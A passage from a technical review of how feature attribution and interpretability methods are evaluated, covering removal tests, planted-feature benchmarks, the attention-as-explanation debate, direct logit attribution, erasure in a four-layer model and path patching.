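Madsen and colleagues propose to solve the problem during training. For each text used to train their language model, Steerling-8B, they choose a masking rate between 0 and 1, replace each token by a mask token with that probability, and train the model to recover the originals. The training texts therefore have almost any proportion of tokens missing, so replacing a token with the mask gives the model a kind of input it was trained on.

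This also avoids the main objection to retraining, because the scores and the results on altered inputs come from the same model. The model's familiarity with altered inputs makes the removal test fairer, but it doesn't make the scores correct. A method still fails the test if its scores don't predict the observed changes.

The mask represents an unknown word rather than a missing one, and the model learns to guess the word. If the rest of the text makes a word obvious, masking it may barely change the output, even though the model used the word when it was there. The test then measures what the word adds beyond the context. Occlusion similarly underrates a patch whose information another patch repeats.

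It is hard to tell how much masking reduces performance because Steerling-8B also has a built-in layer of human-readable concepts. Madsen and colleagues report that adding this layer made the model slightly less efficient, by an amount that stayed fixed as they increased training compute. Across their benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average performance of openly available models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. These are the company's own figures, and they cover the whole design, so they don't show how much of the gap is due to masking.

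The greater practical drawback is that someone has to train the model this way. Madsen had earlier used masking during fine-tuning, which could extend the approach to existing models, but the company expects weaker guarantees from fine-tuning. For a model that has had neither kind of training, the proposal explains why removal tests are unreliable but doesn't make them more reliable.

### Helping a student model

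Another approach tests whether the scores help a second model, without deleting any inputs. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) use it for translation into English from German, French and Arabic in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*. A trained "teacher" model translates, and an attribution method produces a grid of scores linking each source word to each word of the translation. They insert this grid into the attention mechanism of a smaller, untrained "student" by adding it to the student's own attention scores, multiplying or averaging the two, or replacing the student's scores. They then train the student and measure how closely its translations match the target using BLEU, which counts overlapping words and phrases.

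The three most helpful kinds of score were the teacher's attention weights, gradient times activation at an internal layer, and value zeroing, which sets one token's value vector to zero and measures the effect on the other tokens. Integrated gradients, the plain gradient and DeepLIFT helped less, and less consistently.

Attention weights leave out all the downstream processing, so their high rank is more likely due to how well they suit the student model than to their faithfulness. A translation model has to identify which source word corresponds to the word it is about to output, and attention weights in these models roughly indicate that. The experiment also inserts the weights into the same kind of mechanism that produced them.

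Nourbakhsh and colleagues found support for this explanation by training another transformer to reproduce each method's grids from the source text and its translation. The transformer reproduced the attention grids most easily. The better it predicted a method's three highest scores for each word of the translation, the more that method's grids helped the student. This correlation is based on a small number of methods, but it suggests that the grids help most when they are in a form a transformer can easily use.

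The student also gets information it wouldn't have in normal use. The researchers compute the grids from the finished translation, either the human reference or the teacher's own output, and give the student the scores for all its words in advance. The student can even tell the translation's length from the size of the grid. The researchers call this setting idealised and treat the results as relative comparisons between attribution methods. Using the teacher's output as the target makes the test a closer measure of the teacher's behaviour, but not of the process that produced it.

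The experiment therefore measures how useful a grid is to the student. A bilingual person could make a grid of matching words without seeing the teacher, and it would probably help the student a great deal. If the teacher had chosen a word because of a misleading cue elsewhere in the sentence, a faithful grid would point to that cue, and the student might well learn less from that grid.

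## Tests with a known right answer

In removal tests, experimenters use the change in the output to judge whether the scores were right. Some experimenters instead build a case where they already know the right answer. They can arrange the training data so that only one feature predicts the label, or wire a network so that part of the input can't reach a given output. With small transformers, they can choose what each component does.

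The drawback of these tests is that they use networks or data that nobody would use in practice. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, concede that success on an artificial test doesn't guarantee correct scores on natural images, but argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too. Their argument is reasonable only if the cause of the failure also exists in ordinary networks.

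### Images that cannot affect the output

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, started from an existing test called the grid pointing game. It joins four photographs of different classes into a 2×2 grid, runs an attribution method for the class of photograph $i$, and computes the share of the positive scores that falls in the right cell:

$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)}$$

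where $x_i$ is the cell containing photograph $i$ and $A^+(p)$ is the positive score of pixel $p$. A perfect map gets 1 and a uniform one gets 0.25. But the network processes the whole grid, so a dog in one corner may really raise the logit for another breed in the opposite corner. A score in the "wrong" cell could then be correct.

Rao and colleagues' own test, DiFull, fully disconnects the cells. Each photograph goes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, the last part of the network, which turns features into logits. The logit for the top-left photograph can't depend on any pixel in the other three cells, so any nonzero score there is an error. They also put photographs of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right cells. A method that merely finds features of the class will highlight both, although only one of them affects the logit.

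The tests used 2,000 attribution maps per method, first on VGG-11 and ResNet-18. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) then repeated them on deeper networks.

| Method | Result on DiFull | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation | Near-perfect | The gradient is zero for disconnected pixels |
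| Occlusion | Good | Covering a disconnected photograph doesn't change the logit |
| GradCAM | Highlights both photographs of the repeated class | It averages the gradient over the whole grid |
| RISE | Poor | Its random masks cover parts of several cells at once |

GradCAM's error comes from weighting each channel by its average gradient. Suppose a channel that detects dogs has activations of 3, 0, 0 and 3 in the four cells. The logit for the top-left cell has a gradient of 1 there and 0 elsewhere, so the average is 0.25. GradCAM's scores are then 0.75, 0, 0 and 0.75, so half of the total goes to a cell that has no effect on that logit. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient gives 3, 0, 0 and 0. Layer-CAM, a variant that doesn't average the gradients, avoids the error.

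In an ordinary ResNet, however, GradCAM loses nothing by averaging the gradient over positions. The last convolutional layer feeds straight into a layer that averages over all positions, so the gradient is the same at each one. GradCAM's failure on DiFull therefore matters mainly for networks whose later layers treat positions differently. Rao and colleagues give the example of models that learn to focus on a fixed region of the image.

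Passing DiFull doesn't prove much either. Guided backpropagation passes because a zero gradient stays zero, even though its maps may barely depend on the class. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't evaluate the scores inside the correct cell. They also show that, although relevance propagation did well, rewriting a network without changing its outputs can make the z-plus rule give high scores to pixels with no influence.

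### Comparing methods at the same layer

GradCAM usually scores the activations of the last convolutional layer and enlarges the resulting map to the size of the image, while integrated gradients usually scores the pixels. Rao and colleagues argue that comparing the two maps is unfair because GradCAM has a much easier task. They write the network as

$$f_{\text{full}} = f_{\text{explain}} \circ f_{\text{pre}}$$

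and treat $f_{\text{pre}}$ as fixed preprocessing, so that a method explains only $f_{\text{explain}}$. At its usual layer, GradCAM explains only the classification head. It leaves out the earlier layers, so its scores tell us which late activations mattered but not which pixels produced them.

On the grid pointing game, GradCAM at its usual layer did far better than integrated gradients or gradient times input at the pixels. But when Rao and colleagues compared all three at the same layer, they performed about equally well at the last convolutional layer, and GradCAM did very poorly at the input. Differences between the methods at their usual layers are therefore largely due to the choice of layer.

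Noise accounted for some of the difference between layers. On VGG-11, the pixel map from integrated gradients, once blurred, located the right photograph better than GradCAM did at the last layer. Blurring also helped gradient times input on this network, but not on ResNet-18 or on a VGG-11 with batch normalisation. Rao and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation, which recentres the activations around zero, scrambles the signs of the contributions.

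Relevance propagation was the exception. It did well at every depth when most convolutional layers used the z-plus rule. With the $\gamma$-rule, it did poorly at the input when $\gamma$ was 0.01 or less and well when $\gamma$ was larger. Rao and colleagues think that suppressing negative contributions preserves the signs that the scores had at the last layer, so a map that is good there stays good down to the pixels. This fits what Sixt and colleagues found, which is that later layers can brighten or dim a region of a z-plus map but can't change the detail within it. A map can therefore locate the right photograph very well while reflecting little of what the intermediate layers did.

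### Planted objects

Yang and Kim pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, with every kind of object appearing in every kind of scene. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects reduced the first network's accuracy to 9.7%, about chance for ten classes, but raised the second network's from 94.0% to 95.5%. An attribution method should therefore give the objects higher scores in the first network than in the second. GradCAM showed the largest difference between the two networks, while guided backpropagation's maps hardly differed.

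Yang and Kim also optimised patches that still looked like a dog but barely changed a scene classifier's logits. Most methods other than GradCAM and the plain gradient scored the region much higher once it contained the dog, in over 80% of the images. Yang and Kim count these higher scores as false positives.

That may be too harsh, because the test discarded negative scores. Suppose the dog's head adds 5 to a logit and its body subtracts 5. The dog as a whole has no effect, but 5 and −5 are correct scores for its parts. Discarding the −5 leaves only the 5, so a correct map appears to wrongly credit the dog with an effect.

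### Labels that depend only on a planted feature

Planting a feature doesn't guarantee that the network uses it. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) used pictures of dogs and birds whose backgrounds matched the class, and treated the background as the right answer. Zhou, Booth and colleagues found in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) that a network trained on those pictures was also accurate on the animals alone, so the background was not known to be the right answer.

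They solve this by scrambling the labels first. With two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, so a network using only the original content of the images has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, which is chance at $r = 0.5$. They then alter every image that has the new positive label, for example by adding a watermark. A network that reaches 95% accuracy must be using the alteration.

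Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks on pairs of similar bird species. Each network's images had one of five alterations: a watermark, blurred surroundings, a dimmed centre, a strip of shifted colour or a strip of noise. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, the researchers measured how much of the total absolute score fell inside the region $F$ where the alteration could appear:

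$$\mathrm{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|}$$

The expected share of attribution in the relevant regions was close to 100%, but none of the five methods tested was consistently near it. SHAP did best, placing 69% on average in regions that covered 40% of the image, where a random map would place 40%. The maps often showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although the absence was just as informative.

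A target of 1 is stricter than the design justifies. Suppose the logit is $10w - 5 + 3b$, where $w$ is 1 if there is a watermark and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is 1 or −1 depending on something irrelevant. The sign of the logit depends only on $w$, so the network is always right. But $b$ still moves the logit by 3, so a faithful method should give it some of the score. With zero as the baseline for both, the watermark gets 10/13 of the absolute score, or 77%. Scrambling the labels shows which features carry information about the label, but other features can still affect the output. Such effects can't easily explain another of their results. As the networks became more accurate during training, and so relied more on the planted feature, most methods' scores for it rose only slightly or erratically.

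Zhou and colleagues also tested attention weights, using beer reviews with random labels. They changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative. The network was over 97% accurate, so it must have used the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words but received only 8.6% of the attention.

A possible reason is that the network's recurrent layer mixes information from surrounding words into each word's vector before the attention step, so the network can detect which article a review contains from the vectors of other words.

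### Shortcuts the user doesn't know about

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would reveal a shortcut to somebody who, unlike Zhou and colleagues, didn't know what to look for. They used radiographs of hands and knees and photographs of dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

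To check that a network relied on the signal, they added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction changed to the class with the planted signal. They called a network "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

The researchers tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. When the image contained a tag or stripes and they knew to look for them, the maps of spurious networks revealed the signal. The maps were less effective for the blur. On images without the signal, the maps of spurious and normal networks were too similar to identify the spurious ones. The maps could also falsely indicate that a normal network relied on a signal.

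The scores may have been faithful even though they failed on images without the signal. A map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the radiograph, so even a perfect method might give similar maps for both networks. An engineer would need to examine an image with the tag, and might not think to do that unless they already suspected it. The false alarms are better evidence against the scores, because adding the signal rarely changed a normal network's prediction to the class in question.

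Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Depending on the condition, they saw SmoothGrad maps, scores for human-defined concepts, influential training images or only the model's predictions. When participants weren't told about possible shortcuts, none of the explanations helped them detect one. When they were told, the researchers found evidence that the concept scores helped with visible shortcuts, but no evidence that SmoothGrad did.

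*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a measure of this ability that can be compared across all types of explanation.

### Features that stand out but carry no information

An attribution map may highlight a planted watermark because the network relies on it, or only because the watermark is bright and has sharp edges. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, separated these possibilities using 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In one version of the data, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each had it, so it carried no information about the class. A third version had no watermarks.

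They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network ranks a random dog above a random cat. Networks trained on the first version reached 0.92 on similar data but only 0.79 when watermarks were equally common in both classes, so they had learned to rely on the watermark. The researchers then divided the average absolute attribution score in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. For all five methods and all three kinds of training, this ratio was about 2 for images with a watermark and about 1 for the same images without it.

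| Factor | Variation in the ratio explained |
|---|---|
| Whether the test image has a watermark | 45–67% |
| Whether the watermark was informative or balanced in training | 2–3% |

Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour encoding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels. The pictures contained the same information, and networks retrained on them performed about as well. But with two of the methods, GradientSHAP and a version of relevance propagation, adding a watermark now lowered the score of the watermarked area. Multiplying by the pixel's value, as gradient times input does, would have this effect.

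The study casts doubt on a well-known success from 2019, when relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses and the researchers concluded that it had exposed a shortcut. Clark and colleagues suggest that the watermark may have appeared in the maps mainly because it stood out. They raise the same doubt about maps that highlight brain lesions in MRI scans or cancerous cells in tissue images. Tests with planted features can have this problem too, because a conspicuous artefact makes attribution methods look better than they are.

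Clark and colleagues' stronger claim, that the scores are largely independent of the model, doesn't follow. They checked the scores against whether the watermark predicted the class, not whether it changed the output. Networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on ordinary images but 0.85 on the data with 80% and 20% watermarks, so the watermark did affect these networks, and a faithful method should give it some score. They also used absolute values, which had hidden much of the later layers' effect in the randomisation tests. Signed scores might have shown the watermark counting towards "dog" mainly in the networks that had learned the shortcut.

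The results show that a highlighted watermark isn't enough to diagnose a shortcut. They come from one standard type of convolutional network with the methods' default settings, so the methods might do better with other networks or settings. An engineer who sees a watermark highlighted in a map can remove the watermark from a set of images and check whether the predictions change.

### Transformers with a known circuit

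To test scores for internal components, the experimenter has to know what the components do. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a human-readable program into the weights of a transformer, so the programmer knows the circuit, the set of components that carries out the task. According to the paper, compiled models are less expressive, efficient and realistic than trained ones, and nobody is likely to compile a full language model.

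*InterpBench* (2024) uses training to get closer to realistic weights. Each of its 86 transformers learns to perform a task using a chosen circuit. Training swaps internal activations between runs and penalises the network if its output doesn't change as the circuit requires. It also requires components outside the circuit to have no effect on the output.

On the benchmark, ACDC, which patches connections one by one and keeps those that matter, was substantially better at recovering the circuit than subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network. ACDC's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of a version of edge attribution patching that uses integrated gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. In these networks, gradient estimates could therefore identify a circuit about as well as actual interventions. All of these methods take the later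 layers into account, so the comparison doesn't measure how much accuracy a method loses by ignoring them.

*InterpBench* describes itself as a worst-case analysis because methods that fail on its transformers, it argues, won't give faithful results in state-of-the-art language models. A method that succeeds on them may still fail on ordinary language models. The training discourages components from compensating for changes elsewhere, so these transformers probably lack the backup components that make ablation misleading in ordinary models.

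Knowing the circuit also doesn't determine the size of each component's score. In the earlier example, where component B cancels most of what A writes, the whole mechanism is known, yet A's score is 2, 0.4 or 1.2 depending on the question. A compiled transformer could contain such a pair. Both components would belong to the circuit, and a benchmark that checks only membership would accept any of the three scores that was large enough for A to be included.

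## Interventions on attention heads and layers in language models

Nobody knows the full circuit of an ordinary language model, but anyone with its weights can change one component and measure how the output responds. Researchers can use these interventions to check scores for attention heads and layers. The scores differ greatly in how much downstream processing they include. Attention weights leave out even the vectors that a head moves, projection onto the output includes one later step, and ablation includes everything after the ablated component.

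### Attention weights

The dispute over attention weights began with models simpler than transformers. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, worked mostly with recurrent networks, an older design that goes through a text word by word and passes information along. This produces a vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention step averages the vectors with weights $\alpha_t$, and one last layer $\theta$ turns the average into a prediction. For a task with two classes,

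$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t\,(\theta \cdot h_t)\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ converts the logit to a probability. The weights leave out the numbers $\theta \cdot h_t$, which give the effect of each word's vector on the logit.

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out one word. They used Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation that is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For recurrent networks, the average correlation on each dataset was between 0.08 and 0.47 with gradients, and between 0.05 and 0.44 with leaving a word out. When they replaced the recurrent layer with one that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84.

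Both kinds of network do the same thing after the attention step, so the difference must come from before it. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent layer mixes information from the whole text into every $h_t$, which would make the weight on one word's vector a poor measure of that word's importance. The low correlations are therefore good evidence against using attention to score words, but they don't show how much error comes from leaving out later layers.

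The experiments that altered the attention weights are more relevant to that question. In one negative film review, the network gave a high weight to "waste" and put the probability of a positive review at 0.01. Moving the weight to other words, chiefly "was", left the prediction at 0.01, and shuffling the weights at random typically changed it by only 0.006. Under the formula, this can happen if $\theta \cdot h_t$ is about −4.6 for every word, because any set of weights then gives a logit of about −4.6 and a probability of about 0.01.

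Jain and Wallace also searched for the attention weights that differed most from the original ones while changing the output by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured this difference by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can't exceed 0.69. In many examples, the difference came close to that limit. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records. When a record did indicate diabetes, changing the weights also changed the prediction, probably because only a few words revealed the diagnosis.

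#### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results in *Attention is not not Explanation*, but not the search for alternative weights. The average film review in the data has 179 words, so the network combines 179 numbers into one, and many weightings give the same total.

They first tested whether the networks needed attention at all by fixing all the attention weights at the same value and retraining. On two sets of news articles, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) fell only slightly, from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They dropped these datasets because altering weights that a network doesn't need proves little. On the diabetes records, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

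They then trained a complete second network to match the first one's predictions while using different attention weights. Its loss for each text was

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

where TVD is the distance between the two networks' predictions, KL measures how far apart their weights are, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off. Because this network's weights stayed closer to the originals than the separately found ones had, Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the first experiments had greatly exaggerated how easy the weights are to manipulate.

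Their full results are less reassuring. On film reviews, one of the second networks had an average divergence of 0.615 from the original weights, close to the maximum, yet its F1 was 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. On the diabetes records, a similar divergence lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.690. All of the second network's parameters are its own, so a success shows that the task can be done with other attention weights, not that the first network's weights had no effect on its output.

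Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested a simple network that processes each word separately and takes its attention weights from another model. On film reviews, it reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with those from a second network trained to produce different weights. The original weights evidently contain useful information about the words. But, as with the student models for translation, their usefulness to another network doesn't show that they are faithful to the original one.

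Both papers concentrate on classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to extend the second-network method to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but couldn't get it to produce different weights on those tasks. There may therefore be less room to change attention when the output is more complex.

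A newer study, *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), examined a language model that had been told not to use a certain word. Among the prompts where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model used it anyway and 0.012 when it obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases, so these averages don't show why the model obeyed in some cases and not in others.

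#### Including the vector

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed a simple correction. A head multiplies each weight $\alpha$ by a transformed vector $f(x)$, so the paper measures the length of the product,

$$\lVert \alpha f(x) \rVert$$

Suppose a head gives one word a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, but their vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 5. The weighted vectors have lengths of 0.09 and 0.5, so the word with the smaller weight contributes more to the head's output.

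Scoring an attention head by the length of its output vector takes into account everything the head does but nothing that happens afterwards. A long vector may point in a direction that has no effect on the next word, or one that makes the correct word less likely.

### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution, the usual name for projection onto the output, adds the direction. It multiplies each component's output by the vector $u_y$ for token $y$. A head's output is itself a sum, $\sum_t \alpha_t W_O v_t$, over the positions $t$ that it attends to. Here $v_t$ is the head's value vector for position $t$, and $W_O$ is the matrix that converts it into a vector in the residual stream. As Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, one can therefore score each position separately for each head:

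$$c_t = \alpha_t \; u_y \cdot (W_O v_t)$$

The score is the attention weight times the vector's effect on the logit. If a head has a weight of 0.3 on a word but the vector is at right angles to $u_y$, the score is zero.

Layer normalisation complicates this, because the model divides the final residual stream by a measure of its size, $\rho$, before the last multiplication. Rushing and Nanda fix $\rho$ at its value in the original run, while Zeng and colleagues leave the division out. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) also leave it out in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, on the grounds that $\rho$ is nearly the same for all heads at a given step. This gives the right order of heads within a step, but scores from different steps aren't strictly comparable. Neither choice accounts for how removing a component changes $\rho$.

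#### Scores that predict which heads matter

Gema and colleagues used direct scores to find the heads that retrieve information from a long text when the answer doesn't appear there literally. In their example, the text mentions the Eiffel Tower, and the model has to infer that the answer is "Yuki". A head may attend to "Eiffel Tower" but write a vector that raises the logit of "Yuki". Older methods would miss this head because they look for heads that attend to the answer itself.

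For each head, they added up the direct scores from the sentence containing the information and subtracted the average total for equally long stretches of the remaining text. They then ablated the highest-ranked heads by replacing each head's query vector with an average, so that the query no longer depended on the prompt. In the language model Qwen3-8B, ablating the top 50 heads reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.401 to zero. Ablating 50 heads selected with an older attention-based method reduced it only to 0.292, and ablating random heads made little difference.

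Part of the improvement came from the subtraction rather than the direct scores. Using attention weights in the same calculation reduced the overlap to 0.148. In one of the six models, Gemma-3-27B, the attention version did better than the direct scores. Ablating the top 20 heads left an overlap of 0.118 when they were chosen by the attention version and 0.369 when they were chosen by the direct scores.

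Zeng and colleagues used direct scores to decide where to intervene when a user's instruction conflicts with a higher-priority system instruction. Their method finds the heads where the user's instruction contributes more to the next token, then strengthens the value vectors for the system instruction and weakens those for the user's. In one test with Llama-3.1-8B, the share of responses that followed the system instruction rose from 6.8% to 83.5%.

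Both results show that direct scores can be good enough to pick a group of heads, but not that any one head's score is close to the effect of removing it.

### Erasure in a four-layer model

A direct score assumes that what a component writes to the residual stream stays there until the end. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a head for which this is false. They studied GELU-4L, a four-layer language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream, trained on web text and Python code.

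Researchers had speculated in 2021 that models might clear parts of the residual stream. The stream has far fewer dimensions than the heads and neurons that use it, so space may be scarce. Clearing would take three steps: one component writes a vector, later components use it, and another component then adds the vector's negative. To look for this, Janiak and colleagues defined the projection ratio

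$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

where $b$ is the output of a component and $a$ is the residual stream at some later point. A ratio of 1 means that the output is still fully present, and 0 means that nothing is left in that direction. If $a$ is the output of another component instead, a negative ratio means that this component writes against the first one.

They measured the ratio on 300 samples of training text. The clearest case was L0H2, head 2 in layer 0, the first layer. The ratio was about 1 after the head wrote its output, stayed there through layer 1, and was close to 0 after the attention heads in layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently wrote in the opposite direction, and together they erased a median of 90.7% of L0H2's output. The middle half of cases ranged from 70% to 113%, so the heads sometimes removed more than L0H2 had written.

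These heads might have written the same vectors regardless of L0H2. To rule that out, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the residual stream only where the six heads compute their value vectors. The ratio after the layer's attention heads was 0.91 with this patch, compared with 0.12 without it. They estimate that about 85% of the erasure in layer 2 depends on this path. The ratio fell later even in the patched run, so later components probably also contribute to the erasure.

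#### The effect on direct scores

Janiak and colleagues then calculated direct scores for the difference between the logits of the model's two most likely next tokens. For the six erasing heads, they counted only the part of the output that disappeared when L0H2's output was removed. Across 30 samples of training text, L0H2's scores and the erasing heads' scores had a correlation of −0.702. The slope of the fitted line was −0.613, so on average the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution. L0H2 and the erasing heads have the same relation in this trained model as components A and B in the worked example.

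The 61% is well below the 90.7% because the projection ratio measures the vector along its own direction, while the scores measure only its effect on two particular tokens. Six heads could remove most of the vector and still leave, or add, something that affects those tokens. A correlation of −0.702 also accounts for only about half of the variation in the erasing heads' scores, so multiplying a direct score by 0.39 isn't enough to correct it.

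Their last experiment used prompts designed to make the score misleading. They looked for tokens whose output vectors align with what L0H2 usually writes, and for each token they wrote a prompt that made it the model's top prediction.

| End of the prompt | Top prediction | Second prediction | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "either on the top or on the" | bottom | top | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | State | University | 1.89 |
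| A Python class followed by "def" | double underscore | get | 3.02 |
| "the Seventh-day Adventist" | Church | church | 0.94 |

L0H2 had a large direct score in favour of the top prediction on all four prompts. To test whether this score depended on the head's input, Janiak and colleagues replaced the input with 300 random pieces of unrelated text, and the score hardly changed. When they did the same with four other high-scoring heads for each prompt, those scores changed a great deal. Someone using only the direct scores might conclude that L0H2 had used the cupboard prompt to predict that "bottom" should follow "top".

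L0H2 evidently favours "bottom" whatever the text is about, so its score isn't evidence that it used the prompt. This alone doesn't prove erasure, since a head could give a token a constant advantage that no later layer removes. The case against the score depends on both this result and the projection ratios. Janiak and colleagues also describe the scores as high values without a direct effect, which is confusing because the scores measure the direct effect, which is real until later heads cancel much of it.

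They recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers. If a head always adds 1 to the logit of "bottom", it appears to help when the answer is "bottom" and to hurt when the answer is "top", and averaging cancels the two effects. They also recommend combining direct scores with activation patching. Their evidence comes from one head in one small model, chosen because it showed the effect most clearly, so we can't infer from it how often direct scores are misleading in larger models.

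### Patching one path at a time

Activation patching allows a component's replaced output to affect every later component, whereas path patching restricts which of them receive it. Path patching can therefore measure the component's direct effect on the logits separately from its indirect effects through chosen components in between.

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, 2023) applied it to GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers. Given the text "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a number above 32. They measured success by subtracting the total probability of the invalid two-digit endings from that of the valid ones. The difference averaged 81.7%.

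To get replacement outputs, they ran the model on the same sentences with the start year changed to end in 01. A component that normally favours years after 32 then favours years after 01, which makes invalid answers more likely. To test the direct effect of the MLP in layer 10, they sent its output from the altered sentence to the logits and its original output to layer 11. They did the reverse to test indirect effects.

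| MLP layer | Fall in performance, direct path | Fall in performance, through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

Ranking layers by direct effect alone would put layer 8 far below layer 10, although layer 8 has a large effect through later layers. Layer 11 is the last layer, so it can have only a direct effect.

Projecting the attention heads' outputs onto the vocabulary shows that several heads strongly raise the logit of the start year itself, which is 32 in the sentence above and is not a valid answer. Hanna and colleagues conclude that these heads pass the start year to the MLPs, which then raise the logits of later years. The projection correctly shows what the heads write, but their main role depends on how the MLPs use it.

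#### Agreement between projection and path patching

Hanna and colleagues also checked their projections against path patching and found that the two largely agreed. For the three most important neurons in MLP 10, and for the ten most important together, the patterns were essentially identical except for their size. They report reproducing all their other projection results with path patching, including those for whole MLPs and attention heads.

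This is evidence in favour of direct scores, but only on one point. If a component writes $C$ in the original run and $C'$ in the altered one, patching the direct path changes the final residual stream by $C' - C$. Apart from normalisation, the logit then changes by

$$u_y \cdot C' - u_y \cdot C$$

which is just the difference between two projections. The agreement therefore shows that ignoring normalisation did little harm in this case. It couldn't have revealed erasure or any other response by later layers, because patching the direct path deliberately excludes them.

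The study provides better evidence that the components it found are responsible for the model's performance. When Hanna and colleagues gave the original sentence only to the paths in their circuit and the altered sentence to the rest of the model, performance was 72.7%, about nine-tenths of its original level. When they swapped the two sentences, it was −36.6%. The circuit includes both direct and indirect paths, so its success doesn't depend on direct scores alone.

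### Where direct scores are likely to be wrong

Gema and colleagues list three things that a direct score leaves out. The first is the final normalisation, which mostly changes the size of scores and not their order within a step. The second is later attention heads, which may amplify or cancel what a component wrote. If they more than cancel it, the direct score has the wrong sign. The third is later MLPs, because a component may write something that has no direct effect on the answer until an MLP transforms it. Its direct score is then close to zero, however much the answer depends on it.

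The risk therefore increases with the number of layers that follow. Only normalisation can make the direct effect of the last MLP differ from the effect of ablating it, but for a head in the first layer, every later layer can also contribute to the difference, as happened with L0H2. A score that stays the same on unrelated prompts is another warning sign.

The tuned lens is an attempt to correct for this. It fits a linear map at each layer to predict the model's final output from the residual stream. Gema and colleagues argue that this can account for normalisation and later attention, but not for nonlinear MLPs. They are somewhat optimistic about attention, because although later heads average their value vectors linearly, a component's output can also change which positions they attend to, and that effect isn't linear. The map also learns which signals usually go with an output, whether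 or not they cause it.

With the tuned lens, the highest-scoring heads in Gemma-3-27B were still mostly in layers 35 to 60 of 62. Two heads in layer 11 scored among the highest only with this correction. Gema and colleagues treat them as candidates that the direct scores ranked too low.

#### Comparison with activation patching

For a more demanding check, they ran activation patching on two models. They ran each model on a text with the relevant sentence and on a version with that sentence missing or scrambled. They then inserted one head's output from the intact text into the run on the damaged text and measured how much the correct answer gained on its strongest competitor. This measurement includes the effects of all the later layers.

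Both methods placed most of their top heads in the upper layers, but they shared only two of their top ten heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. Gema and colleagues therefore treat their selected heads as a group that matters together, and don't claim that each head is important by itself. This is the right reading of the ablation results, but it means the direct scores were a poor guide to the effect of patching single heads.

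In Gemma-3-12B, several heads in the first layer had high direct scores but little effect when patched, possibly because later layers change or remove what these heads write. Gema and colleagues instead suggest that parallel paths compensate when a single head is missing. That would explain a small effect from ablation, but it doesn't fit their experiment well, because they restored one head in a damaged run, where any parallel head also lacked the information.

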